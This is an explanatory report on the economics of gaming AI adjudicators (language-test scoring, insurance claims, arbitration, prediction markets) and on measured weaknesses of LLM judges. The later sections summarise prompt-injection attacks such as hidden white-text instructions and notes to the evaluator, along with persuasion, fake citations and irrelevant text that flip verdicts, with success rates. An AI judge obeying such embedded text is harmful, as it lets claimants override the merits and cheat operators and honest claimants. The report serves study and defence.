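# Financial incentives to find and exploit weaknesses in AI systems that decide claims, grades and disputes

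## What AI adjudicators decide and what counts as exploiting them

An AI adjudicator is an AI system whose verdict, score or draft decision decides or strongly influences who gets money, a credential or access to something. Such systems score language tests, screen insurance claims, review advertisements and draft arbitration awards, and some people have proposed letting them settle financial bets. When a verdict is worth a lot, the people who submit material for judgment have a reason to learn what affects it besides the merits of their case.

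The Pearson Test of English (PTE) is a simple example. Its scores help determine who may study, work or settle in a country, and software does most of the scoring. A test-taker with weak English can memorise an essay with gaps in it, then fill the gaps with words from the question. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these templates from the web. It begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank, and continues for a whole essay with linking phrases and long words that would suit nearly any topic. Test-takers use templates because the test draws on too large a pool of questions for them to memorise a finished essay for each, whereas one template can be used for any question in the pool.

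### Quirks, exploits and repeat players

Pearson is the operator in this case, meaning the body that runs the adjudicator and sets its rules. The test-taker is a claimant, meaning anyone who submits something for a verdict. Claimants also include patients, hospitals, advertisers and parties to a dispute.

A quirk is a feature of a submission that changes the verdict but has no bearing on the merits. An exploit is a repeatable way of using a quirk to get a better verdict. For example, if a scoring engine gives extra marks to essays that repeat the wording of the question, that repetition is a quirk. If a coaching school advises students to copy the question into their first and last paragraphs, that technique is an exploit, provided it works on more than one essay.

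That proviso excludes some of what test-takers believe. Hughes and Clesham (2024), in the Pearson report *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, describe candidates whose coaches had told them to imitate a British accent, speak like a robot or speak unnaturally fast, all because of mistaken ideas about what the software rewards. Finding out which tips work takes trials, which cost money. A repeat player, meaning a claimant or intermediary with many cases before the same adjudicator, has an advantage because it can spread the cost of finding a weakness over all of them. *Test-takers have a say* (2023), an interview study, includes an English tutor who routinely sat the tests to check whether the strategies worked. Few candidates would pay a test fee just to run an experiment, but a tutor with many students might.

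A verdict won through an exploit can still be correct. For example, an AI may approve an operation that a patient plainly needs because the clinic's letter contains a phrase unrelated to that need. The harm is that verdicts depend less on the merits of each case, since the same phrase would have worked for a patient who did not need the operation.

### How a language model reaches a verdict

Many of the newer adjudicators are LLM judges: large language models that an operator has instructed to score, compare or decide on submissions. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define such a judge as a function,

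R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X, C),

where X is the submission, C is the context (the instructions, the criteria, perhaps some examples with their correct scores), θ stands for the numbers that training has fixed inside the model, and R is the verdict. X may be a single essay that needs a mark, two answers of which the model must pick the better, or a longer list for it to rank.

The operator writes something like "score this essay from 0 to 5 for relevance and reply with the number only", and software pastes the essay underneath. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. If "4" is the most probable, the model normally replies "4", and the operator's software records that as the score. Some systems choose among the likely tokens partly at random, so the same essay can get a 4 on one run and a 3 on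 the next. Operators may combine several runs to even this out.

The numbers in θ do not change from case to case, so a trick that works once will usually work again, for anyone, until the operator changes the model or the instructions. The calculation also has no step that separates the merits of a case from the rest of the text, so every token in the submission feeds into the probability of every possible verdict. Training pushes the model towards weighing what a sensible human reader would weigh, but it does not always succeed. Al Masoud and colleagues mention the familiar lapse of position bias, in which the order of the answers a model compares can affect which one it prefers.

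A prompt injection is text in a submission that the model treats as an instruction instead of as material to judge. It can work because the model receives the operator's instructions and the submission in the same stream of tokens, and has learned in training to follow instructions in that stream. For example, a contractor in a payment dispute might add a line to an exhibit, in white letters on a white page, telling any automated reader to find for the contractor. A human examiner who noticed the line would know who had written it and why, but the model may follow it. Operators can put markers around the submission, and developers can train models to give no authority to anything between the markers. These measures rely on the model's learned tendencies, so they make the confusion rarer but not impossible. The attacks surveyed by Al Masoud and colleagues include one from 2024, by Shi and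 colleagues, that uses an injection to make an AI judge select whichever answer the attacker has chosen.

Not every AI adjudicator is an LLM judge. Pearson has scored the PTE by machine since 2009, long before LLMs existed, and some of the tools that health insurers use only predict an outcome from data. These systems do not follow instructions, so hidden ones (prompt injection) do not affect them. They can still have quirks, and any scorer that rewards the surface features of good writing, whether or not it is an LLM, is vulnerable to memorised essays.

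### Where such systems stand in 2026

| Field | What rides on the verdict | What the AI does | Does a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests (PTE) | University places, jobs, residence rights | Scores speech and writing, flags memorised text | In part: people check some answers, software scores the rest |
| Health claims (US) | Payment for treatment, or permission for it in advance | Compares requests with coverage rules, summarises files, recommends | Often for denials, where many plans have a legal duty to use a medical professional; approvals can be automatic |
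| Advertisement and content review | Whether an advertisement runs, a post stays up or an account keeps its access | Takes many of the first decisions on large platforms | Often not at first; people hear some of the appeals |
| Arbitration (American Arbitration Association) | The sum in dispute | Summarises the case, analyses the issues, drafts an award | Yes, a human arbitrator |
| Prediction markets | The payout on every contract in the market | Researchers have tested it as a judge; some want it to decide | Yes, at the largest platforms, whenever an outcome is in dispute |

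The last column is less reliable than it looks. In health insurance, a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners found that 37% of large insurers used AI for prior authorization (approval before treatment) and 44% for adjudicating claims. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), who report those figures in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, doubt that the medical professional who must review a denial always provides a real check. If an AI tool has assembled the evidence and written the summary, the reviewer may begin with an answer already in mind. This concern is reasonable, but the size of the problem is unknown because, as they note, there is little concrete evidence on how well these tools perform.

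Humans can also take on more of the work over time. According to Hughes and Clesham, Pearson let its software adjust scores for memorised answers on its own from 2022, then planned to add expert human review in 2024. Pearson announced a further mix of AI and human experts for August 2025, to catch copied or unoriginal responses. *The PTE Now Has Human Raters*, a TOEFL Resources blog post about a Pearson webinar, reports that people now check every answer to two of the speaking tasks, but only for content, while the software still grades pronunciation and the rest.

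Arbitration is the most cautious of the deployments. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a service that takes two-party commercial and construction cases that can be decided on documents alone, and only if both sides agree. The parties can correct the AI's summaries of their case, but they do not see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. Those go to a human arbitrator, who edits the draft and issues the final version. There is little evidence yet of how much arbitrators change the drafts. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not yet produced its first award by March 2026.

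Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, still rely on people to decide how each bet turned out, a step called resolution. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes the two main arrangements. Kalshi has an internal team that checks outcomes against sources named in advance. Polymarket uses a blockchain protocol called UMA, where someone posts a bond behind a proposed outcome, which stands unless another person challenges it. Roughly 1.5% of proposals are challenged, and holders of UMA's token can end up voting on the challenged ones. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, put the trading volume in disputed Polymarket events at $972 million. They also gave 259 of the disputes to language models with web search, and the best model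 agreed with UMA's final decision in 89.58% of them. Newer models may do better, but agreeing with a vote that traders themselves often contest is not quite the same as being right. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay on the site of the venture investor a16z crypto, proposes fixing a particular model and prompt when a contract opens and letting the model's output decide who gets paid.

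### Improving, presenting, gaming and lying

A claimant can seek a better verdict in four ways, and only some of them are objectionable. Suppose a doctor asks an insurer to approve a scan for back pain, and the insurer pays only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The doctor can improve the substance of the request by sending the patient to physiotherapy for six weeks. If the patient has already been, the doctor can improve the presentation by moving the dates from page nine to the first line, which leaves the facts unchanged but helps a reader find them sooner. The doctor can also game the system by adding a stock phrase, regardless of the patient's condition, because requests containing it tend to pass. Gaming means changing a submission to raise its score without improving what the operator wants the score to measure. Finally, the doctor can commit fraud by inventing the physiotherapy.

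Improvement changes the facts and fraud misstates them, so anyone who can check the facts can recognise either. The false statement can be outside the submission. The a16z crypto essay describes a bet on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on one online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Presentation and gaming both alter only the wording. Neither would change the verdict of a reader with unlimited time and perfect attention, which is why they are so hard to tell apart.

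Improving how a request is presented can become a way of gaming the system. Mello and colleagues describe AI tools that help clinics explain why a treatment is necessary, attach the right documents and check that nothing is missing, all of which should reduce denials caused by poor paperwork. Such a tool might also rewrite each request in the wording of the insurer's own coverage policy. Every statement would be true, and the request would be easier to check. But if the insurer's model favors matching wording in itself, the rewriting would also help requests with weak supporting facts. The doctor could not tell whether a request was approved because it was clearer or because its wording matched the policy.

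It is also hard to say when using an essay template counts as exploitation. Hughes and Clesham treat gaming as a spectrum. A good argumentative essay needs some stock phrases, such as "in conclusion", while long memorised passages are unacceptable. The grey area between them includes responses that borrow some known template language but still answer the question properly. Pearson's human raters adjust a score only when much of the response is memorised and the test-taker's own part also fails to do enough. That rule is sensible, but it requires two judgments of degree, and people make them differently. Samant and colleagues report that when Pearson had pairs of raters label 4,000 responses as templated or not, they agreed on 77.25%. Since most of the responses were templated, a fair amount of that agreement would have been due to chance. The kappa statistic, which corrects for this, was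 0.446, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Samant and colleagues also note that a rater who sees a template for the first time tends to give the test-taker the benefit of the doubt. The rater recognizes the template only after reading nearly the same sentences several times. So the evidence of gaming may lie only in a submission's similarity to hundreds of others, which the operator can see but a single examiner often cannot. Under the 2022 system, a response above the software's threshold for gaming received a zero, so an honest writer flagged by mistake would also receive one.

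Sometimes the parties do not even agree on the merits. Wen and colleagues recount a Polymarket bet, with more than $200 million in trading, on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disputed whether the outfit was a suit. In a case like this, the parties would also disagree about which features are quirks, meaning features that have no bearing on the merits.

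Claimants study human judges too. Lawyers put the strongest point first because attention fades, quote the judge's earlier opinions with approval, and choose which sympathetic fact to open with. This is lawful, and clients pay well for it, so using a judge's habits cannot by itself make an exploit objectionable. In court an opponent usually gets to answer, and what persuades one judge may irritate the next, whereas a single model may decide every case that an operator handles, often with nobody on the other side reading the submission. But these differences are of degree, and "exploit" is best taken as a description of how a verdict came about, leaving open whether anyone did wrong.

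A claimant who finds an exploit may be able to make money by using it quietly, selling it or reporting it to the operator, so it is unclear whether markets expose weaknesses in AI adjudicators or reward people for keeping them hidden. It is also unclear how fast an exploit spreads once someone has found it, and whether the operator can fix the weakness before it does. If people are going to search for weaknesses anyway, can operators benefit from the search, for instance by paying a bounty to people who report weaknesses instead of using them?

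## When looking for an exploit pays

A search for an exploit is an investment. The claimant pays for trials first, without knowing whether they will turn anything up, and earns the money back only by using the exploit on real cases. A short formula gives the net gain:

net gain = N × (Δp × S − c − q × F) − K

N is the number of cases in which the claimant will use the exploit. Each use raises the chance of winning that case by Δp and costs c. The stake, S, is what a win is worth. The operator detects each use with probability q and then imposes a penalty F, such as a fine, a cancelled score or a closed account. The claimant pays the search cost, K, once, however many cases there are.

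Suppose a company that files insurance claims for clinics spends $20,000 to find a phrase that makes an insurer's model ten percentage points more likely to approve a doubtful claim. Each doubtful claim is worth $500, so the phrase brings in an extra $50 per claim on average. Adding it costs $5 in staff time. The insurer notices one use in a hundred and the penalty is $1,000, so the expected penalty is $10 per claim. That leaves $35 per claim, and the company recovers its $20,000 on the 572nd claim.

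| Cases (N) | Search cost per case | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | −$19,965 |
| 100 | $200 | −$16,500 |
| 572 | $34.97 | $20 |
| 2,000 | $10 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $2 | $330,000 |

The figures are illustrative, but the same pattern holds for any figures. The search pays for anyone with enough cases if the part in brackets is positive. If it is negative, each extra case adds to the loss, so the search pays for nobody.

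### Repeat players and intermediaries

A clinic with 100 doubtful claims would lose money by paying for this search, while a firm with 10,000 would come out $330,000 ahead, even though the phrase works equally well for both. This is the repeat player's advantage, and an intermediary can create it by pooling claims from clients who are each too small to have it. Twenty clinics with 100 claims each have no reason to search separately, but a billing company that serves all of them has 2,000 claims and would gain $50,000 to share with them. A coaching school is in the same position with its students.

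The intermediary does not always bear the penalty, either. If a test company cancels a student's score, the coach has already been paid. On the numbers above, a student who understood the risk would pay at most $35 for the exploit, while one who did not know about the penalty might pay up to $45. If the chance of detection rises to 5%, the student loses $5 per use on average, but the coach can still charge the student who does not know about the penalty up to $45.

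A large enough stake can make the search worthwhile even for a claimant with only one case. With the other numbers unchanged, the stake would have to be above $200,150. A party to a construction arbitration or a trader with a large position in one prediction market might well have that much at stake.

The formula leaves out the chance that a search fails. If only one search in four finds an exploit, each exploit costs $80,000 on average and the break-even point rises to 2,286 cases. Repeat players may also have more to lose than the formula assumes, because a billing company dropped by an insurer loses its honest business with that insurer too. If that raised the large firm's penalty to $5,000, the firm would lose $5 per case.

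The most important omission is that an operator who detects an exploit may fix the weakness as well as punish the user. With a 1% chance of detection, the first detection comes after 100 uses on average. If the operator fixes the weakness then, the exploit will have earned about $3,500, far less than the search cost. A repeat player then profits only by using the exploit on many cases before the operator reacts. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report of a man who did roughly this to a company that made loans by phone. He studied its approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished, which also let him avoid the penalty.

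### Rules that anticipate the response

The operator can try to choose a scoring rule that still works after claimants have responded to it. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it up as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to any set of features. Contestant starts with features x, can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises

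f(y) − c(x, y).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a Contestant facing rejection will change features if an acceptable set costs less than 2. Jury wants its verdict on the changed features to match the correct verdict on the original ones for as many people as possible. Jury moves first and knows the costs, so the best rule accounts for Contestant's response.

In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better. If it admits on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose that books cost $10 each, that a place is worth $1,000 to every family, and that the school wants to admit children whose homes had at least 200 books before anyone started buying. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in, since the hundredth would use up the whole gain. The school's best rule is therefore to require 299 books. Families with 200 will buy 99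 more, while families with 199 would need 100 more and won't find it worth the money. The school admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their parents must spend hundreds of dollars on useless books.

Nobody is ever punished here, and K in the payoff formula is zero because the rule is public. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies the missing lever as audit risk, which corresponds to q × F.

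The best rule is easy to find in the school example because the cost of moving from one number of books to another is just the difference in price. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for such costs and some more general ones. They also tested it on review spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was rough. But they prove that for arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that is better than its close neighbours.

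### When a rule rewards real effort

Buying books nobody reads is pure gaming, but people sometimes respond to a rule in ways the operator wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can encourage such responses. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The actions raise features such as exam marks, and the evaluator sees only the features.

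One example is a teacher who grades on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and looking up answers online raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 3 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 4 points to one of them. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 3 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or looking up answers adds 2, so the student studies. If the test counts for 90%, an hour of cheating adds 3.6 points, more than studying does. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between 25% and 75% of the grade.

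Now suppose that cheating and copying each add 7 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 3.5 points on both marks, which is more than an hour of study would add to either. No choice of weights can make study worthwhile, because the student can always swap it for something that improves every feature the teacher sees. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when no such swap exists, some weighted sum of the features will reward the effort the evaluator wants. More complicated rules can't reward any kind of effort that a weighted sum can't, provided that better features never lower the score.

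A test company can compare how much an evening of memorising an essay template and an evening of English practice each add to a candidate's marks for vocabulary and structure. If memorising adds more to both marks, changing their weights will not get candidates to practise. The company has to add a mark for something the template does not improve, such as whether the essay answers the question.

### Unequal ability to game

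The threshold of 299 books works only because every family pays the same price for books. If some families can borrow books for free from a relative's shop, they will meet any threshold, and the school will admit both children from bookish homes and children whose relatives own bookshops.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) analyse the general form of this case in *Muddled Information*. In their model, people differ in their natural action (what they would do if nobody were judging them) and in their gaming ability (how easily they can do more than that). An observer sees only the action and cannot tell how much of it comes from each source. When there is little to gain, hardly anyone games, so differences in behaviour mostly reflect differences in natural action. As the stakes rise, or manipulation gets easier, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

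In the billing example, an insurer's approvals would depend increasingly on which company filed the claim. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to an additional observer can make those actions less informative to the existing observers. If immigration officials started relying on a language score that only universities had used, universities might therefore learn less from it, because candidates would have more reason to game it.

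Gaming does not always make a score less accurate. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, compares similar Brazilian students who took the same test either as a low-stakes check on their school or as an entrance exam for top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the entrance exam, which is consistent with wealthier students having prepared for it. Yet the entrance exam scores better predicted how students did in college. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) shows by simulation that gaming can improve a prediction if the people who find it easy are also the people the rule is meant to pick out. That is plausible for exam preparation, which takes persistence and may teach something. It is much less plausible when one billing company happens to know a phrase that gets claims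 approved, since knowing the phrase has no obvious connection with how ill the patients are.

### Colombian officials and the poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a questionnaire, the Census of the Poor, to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials arranged the interviews and processed the answers, and a central government computer program converted them into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or below qualified. Sometime after July 1997 the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a sharp break in the distribution of scores appeared at the same time, exactly at the eligibility threshold.

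In a 2010 draft of the study, Camacho and Conover describe records of about 18 million people in urban areas, interviewed between 1994 and 2003. From 1998 on, far more people had scores just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the difference grew over time. Poverty from the 1999 recession would not by itself produce a jump at exactly the cutoff. Household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which respondents had no benefits to gain, show no jump there.

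Scores recalculated from the recorded answers mostly matched the original scores, so whoever lowered the scores had generally changed the answers and let the program calculate the result. A search for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers flagged about 415,000 people. Of these, 97% fell below the threshold, compared with about half the population in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions.

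By a rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, which cost around 7% of the health and social security budget.

The payoff formula fits this case well. With the pamphlet, finding the exploit took almost no effort, and a municipal office could use what it learned on thousands of families. Local politicians stood to gain votes, and the jump at the threshold was larger where mayoral elections were closer. This incentive existed before municipalities learned the eligibility formula, and learning it seems to have changed their method. Before the 1997 election, when many residents thought that an interview was enough to qualify, municipalities had carried out unusually large numbers of interviews.

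By the definitions used for AI adjudicators, most of this was fraud rather than gaming, because it relied on false answers. Officials who knew the formula could work out which false answers would lower a score. The timing is also weaker evidence than an experiment would be. All municipalities could learn the formula at about the same time, and officials may have come under more pressure to supply low scores as residents gradually found out that they needed them.

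### Paying people to fool an algorithm in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled who knew the rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, like the apps that use such data to decide on small loans. In some weeks the researchers paid participants a flat amount, so the app recorded their normal behaviour. In other weeks the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

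They then offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to anyone the app classified as, for example, a high earner. Some participants faced a standard rule fitted to normal behaviour, while others faced a "strategy-robust" rule that gave less weight to behaviours people could easily change. The researchers also randomly chose who would see the formula. In a 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues give an example of what those participants saw: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Those participants could also use on-screen sliders to work out what different behaviour would earn.

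When participants saw the formula, 75.4% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with only 38.5% when they did not. Without the formula, people trying to look like high earners tended to send more texts, although the rule deducted money for them. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but the overall difference is clear.

Disclosing the standard rule raised its typical error in a week's payment by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The robust rule had an error of $4.13 when disclosed, 9.3% higher than the standard rule's error when secret. When both rules were secret, they were about equally accurate. These figures pool all the characteristics the app was used to predict. For income alone, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise, and the rules predicted income poorly whether or not they were disclosed.

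Some behaviours were far easier to change than others. For the same reward, people changed the number of texts they sent 49 times as much as the number of people they called during working hours. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the system found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

No participant had many cases, the most anyone could earn in a week was about $10, and there was no penalty for gaming. People gamed the rule anyway, because the researchers had already done the searching for them. The researchers showed the formula on the screen. According to Björkegren and colleagues in the 2020 version, they had also used focus groups to find the best ways of changing each behaviour, and discussed such methods with participants when they joined. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens once an exploit is common knowledge, but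 weaker evidence of who would pay to discover one.

### What carries over to language models

The payoff formula applies unchanged to an LLM judge, because claimants can reuse an exploit there too. When some people are better than others at gaming an LLM judge, its scores also become less informative, as any other scores would.

The methods for designing a robust rule are harder to transfer. In Kenya the researchers had a list of behaviours, estimated how hard each was to change and gave less weight to the easy ones. There is no such list for an LLM judge, because a quirk might be any pattern in the text, and the operator may not know about it until somebody uses it. Text is also easier to change. A person who wants to appear to make more calls has to make them, but rewording a request takes almost no effort, especially if another language model does it. An operator who gave little weight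 to everything that is easy to change would have to ignore wording and rely on facts that can be checked elsewhere. That might be a good policy for an insurer, since a clinic's records show whether the patient had six weeks of physiotherapy. It doesn't help a test company, because the wording of an essay is a large part of what the test is supposed to measure.

Disclosure also reveals less when the judge is an LLM. A participant in Kenya could read the formula and see that calls earned money. But if an operator published an LLM judge's instructions, and even all the model's weights, nobody could tell from reading them which phrases raise the score. K would not fall to zero, but it might still fall a long way, since anyone with a copy of the judge could privately test as many drafts as they liked.

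When the operator keeps the model secret, claimants have to guess how it works, and the Kenyan results suggest that many will guess wrong, like the PTE candidates who imitated a British accent. Theorists have begun to study this situation. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who do not fully understand the rule they face, for example because it is too complex or the operator treats it as proprietary.

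Kleinberg and Raghavan's result should be applied more cautiously, because it assumes that better features never lower the score. That isn't guaranteed with an LLM judge, where a phrase that helps one letter may hurt another. Björkegren and colleagues suggest in the 2020 version that simple weighted sums may approximate what people believe about complicated rules. That seems right for advice such as "use long words", but a weighted sum does not describe a prompt injection, which can decide the verdict regardless of everything else in the submission.

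The difference matters most when an exploit becomes common. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if everyone has the same gaming ability, gaming shifts everyone's behaviour equally and the predictions stay as accurate as before, although people waste effort on gaming. If a stock phrase adds half a point to every essay, the operator can raise the pass mark by half a point. But no pass mark will separate good essays from bad if a hidden instruction gives every essay full marks. The harm a quirk can do therefore depends on the size of Δp and how much it varies between submissions, and an operator can only learn these for an LLM judge by measuring them.

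## Which weaknesses have been measured in language-model judges

An exploit is worth paying for only if it changes enough verdicts. The payoff formula represents this effect as Δp, the increase in the chance of winning a case. Researchers can estimate Δp by giving an LLM judge the same submission twice, once unaltered and once with a change irrelevant to the merits. The flip rate is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong after the change, and it estimates Δp for claims the judge would have correctly rejected. Judges also contradict themselves on identical input, so a flip rate means little unless it is well above the rate at which they do so.

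The weaknesses measured so far fall into six groups, according to what influences the verdict: style and length, persuasive language, claims of authority, irrelevant added text, embedded instructions, and information about the verdict's consequences.

### Style and length

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning, and GPT-5.6 with and without it as LLM judges. In most tests, the judge had to pick the better of two answers. On one set of 1,350 pairs, the LLM judges' accuracy fell by 8.7 to 19.2 percentage points when the worse answer was the more elaborate one.

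Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return only a probability, an option or a score rather than text, so they are cheap to run on many cases. One of them, TypeSafe's Jev, lost 12.9 points to elaborate wrong answers, but only 0.1 when it had a reference answer. That remedy works only for questions with a single right answer, which most essay questions don't have.

Emotional tone had a much larger effect. When an angry, fearful or sad version replaced the better answer, the LLM judges reversed between 58% and 91% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the emotion. The figures barely changed when Subramanian kept only the rewrites that both GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 rated as the same in substance.

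This weakness hurts the writer, so nobody would trigger it on purpose, but people who know about it can avoid it. Subramanian compared pairs of answers, and the effect might be different for a letter judged on its own. If it carries over to single letters, a patient who writes an angry appeal will do worse than a patient whose clinic pays a billing company to write a calm appeal.

### Persuasive language

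Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, asked 14 LLM judges to score wrong solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5. They then added persuasive text to each solution, using one of seven strategies, without changing the maths. The table gives their results for four of the judges on six sets of problems, or 24 combinations for each strategy.

| Strategy | What the added text does | Combinations in which the score rose | Average rise in those combinations |
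|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Stresses the writer's effort and hopes for a fair return | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | Suggests that the judge has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | Links the solution to the judge's own role and values | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | Mentions an expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
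| Pity | Mentions hardship | 7 | 0.89% |

These effects are small, and the last column overstates them because it leaves out every combination in which the score fell or stayed the same. The largest rise was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one set went from 3.88 to 4.19. A rise of that size matters only to someone close to a pass mark. The judges' usual leniency probably raised the scores of weak answers more than persuasion did. Without any persuasion, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the wrong solutions an average of about 3.5 on five of the six sets. Some of those solutions may have deserved part marks, since many contained a single slip in otherwise sound work. Combining strategies increased the effect, and larger models were not much more resistant than small ones.

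Persuasion should not affect a maths grade, but a judge in a legal dispute must be open to it to give the parties a fair hearing. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much the outcome depends on who is arguing. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four LLMs acting as advocates wrote a total of 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge set-ups then decided cases after reading one argument for each side, each from a different advocate.

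The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the outcome depended only on the case. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, because a better advocate may notice a point that the other missed. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, that advocate usually beat the same advocate without the summary, though mostly by a small margin. Legal content therefore explains part of the advantage, but the experiment can't show how much.

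The effect of argument order is easier to interpret, since order can't be a merit of either side. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials for the large commercial models and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very consistent when it saw no arguments, so its rate of 16% to 18% is probably a real effect of order. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less consistent, so its rate of 11% may be just noise.

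Many AI adjudicators receive arguments from only one side. In a further test, the judge first decided each case on the facts alone, then read an argument for the opposite result with no reply from the other party. The large commercial models changed their decision in 7% to 19% of trials, while many of the smaller and open models did so in more than 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 55% to 66% of trials when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision, compared with 11% to 18% otherwise. An operator that lets claimants appeal within the same conversation may unintentionally make its judge more lenient.

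### Claims of authority

Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every LLM judge that Subramanian tested, including Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning. Making the worse answer longer changed only 1% to 6% of verdicts in the same group of tests, so random variation can't explain the effect of the fake citations.

Using a made-up citation would be fraud rather than gaming, because the citation is a false statement, and an operator could catch it by looking up the source. A real but barely relevant citation would be harder to catch and might influence the judge just as much, but the experiment did not test this.

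### Irrelevant added text

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed pieces of text before or after 600 AI replies to harmful requests, without changing the replies themselves. Half the replies were harmful and half were refusals, and eight automated judges had to say whether each was safe. For most of the judges, the researchers also measured how often identical input received different verdicts.

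Text that only set a tone, such as a disclaimer, flipped at most 2.1% of any judge's correct verdicts on average. Text that added a claim could flip more. One such addition flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, although that judge contradicted itself on only 0.5% of unaltered replies. The same addition flipped 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A different addition had the most effect on Llama Guard 4, a model built for content moderation, flipping 12.3% of its verdicts but only 1% of GPT-4o mini's.

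A claimant who faces a new judge may therefore have to search for a weakness again. Changing the instructions can have the same effect as changing the model. With a stricter grading prompt, GPT-4o mini's flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. Some added text also backfired, leading Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama Guard 4 to catch harmful replies they had previously missed. A test-taker who buys an untested tip could also lose marks.

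### Embedded instructions

Prompt injection used to work well on the best models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several attacks succeeded between 25% and 46% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models.

Subramanian told every judge to ignore claims about grading, then added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer in each of 300 pairs. The note flipped only 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts of Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as evidence that the answer was bad. The gap between these figures and those for GPT-4 is very large, but it isn't an exact measure of progress because the attacks were different.

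Small models are still easier to mislead. The same note flipped 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop. Among the 14 decision models, the rate ranged from zero to 49%, and Jev's was 23.3%. An operator with millions of cases has a reason to choose a cheap judge, but can't tell from its price and average accuracy which end of that range it is at.

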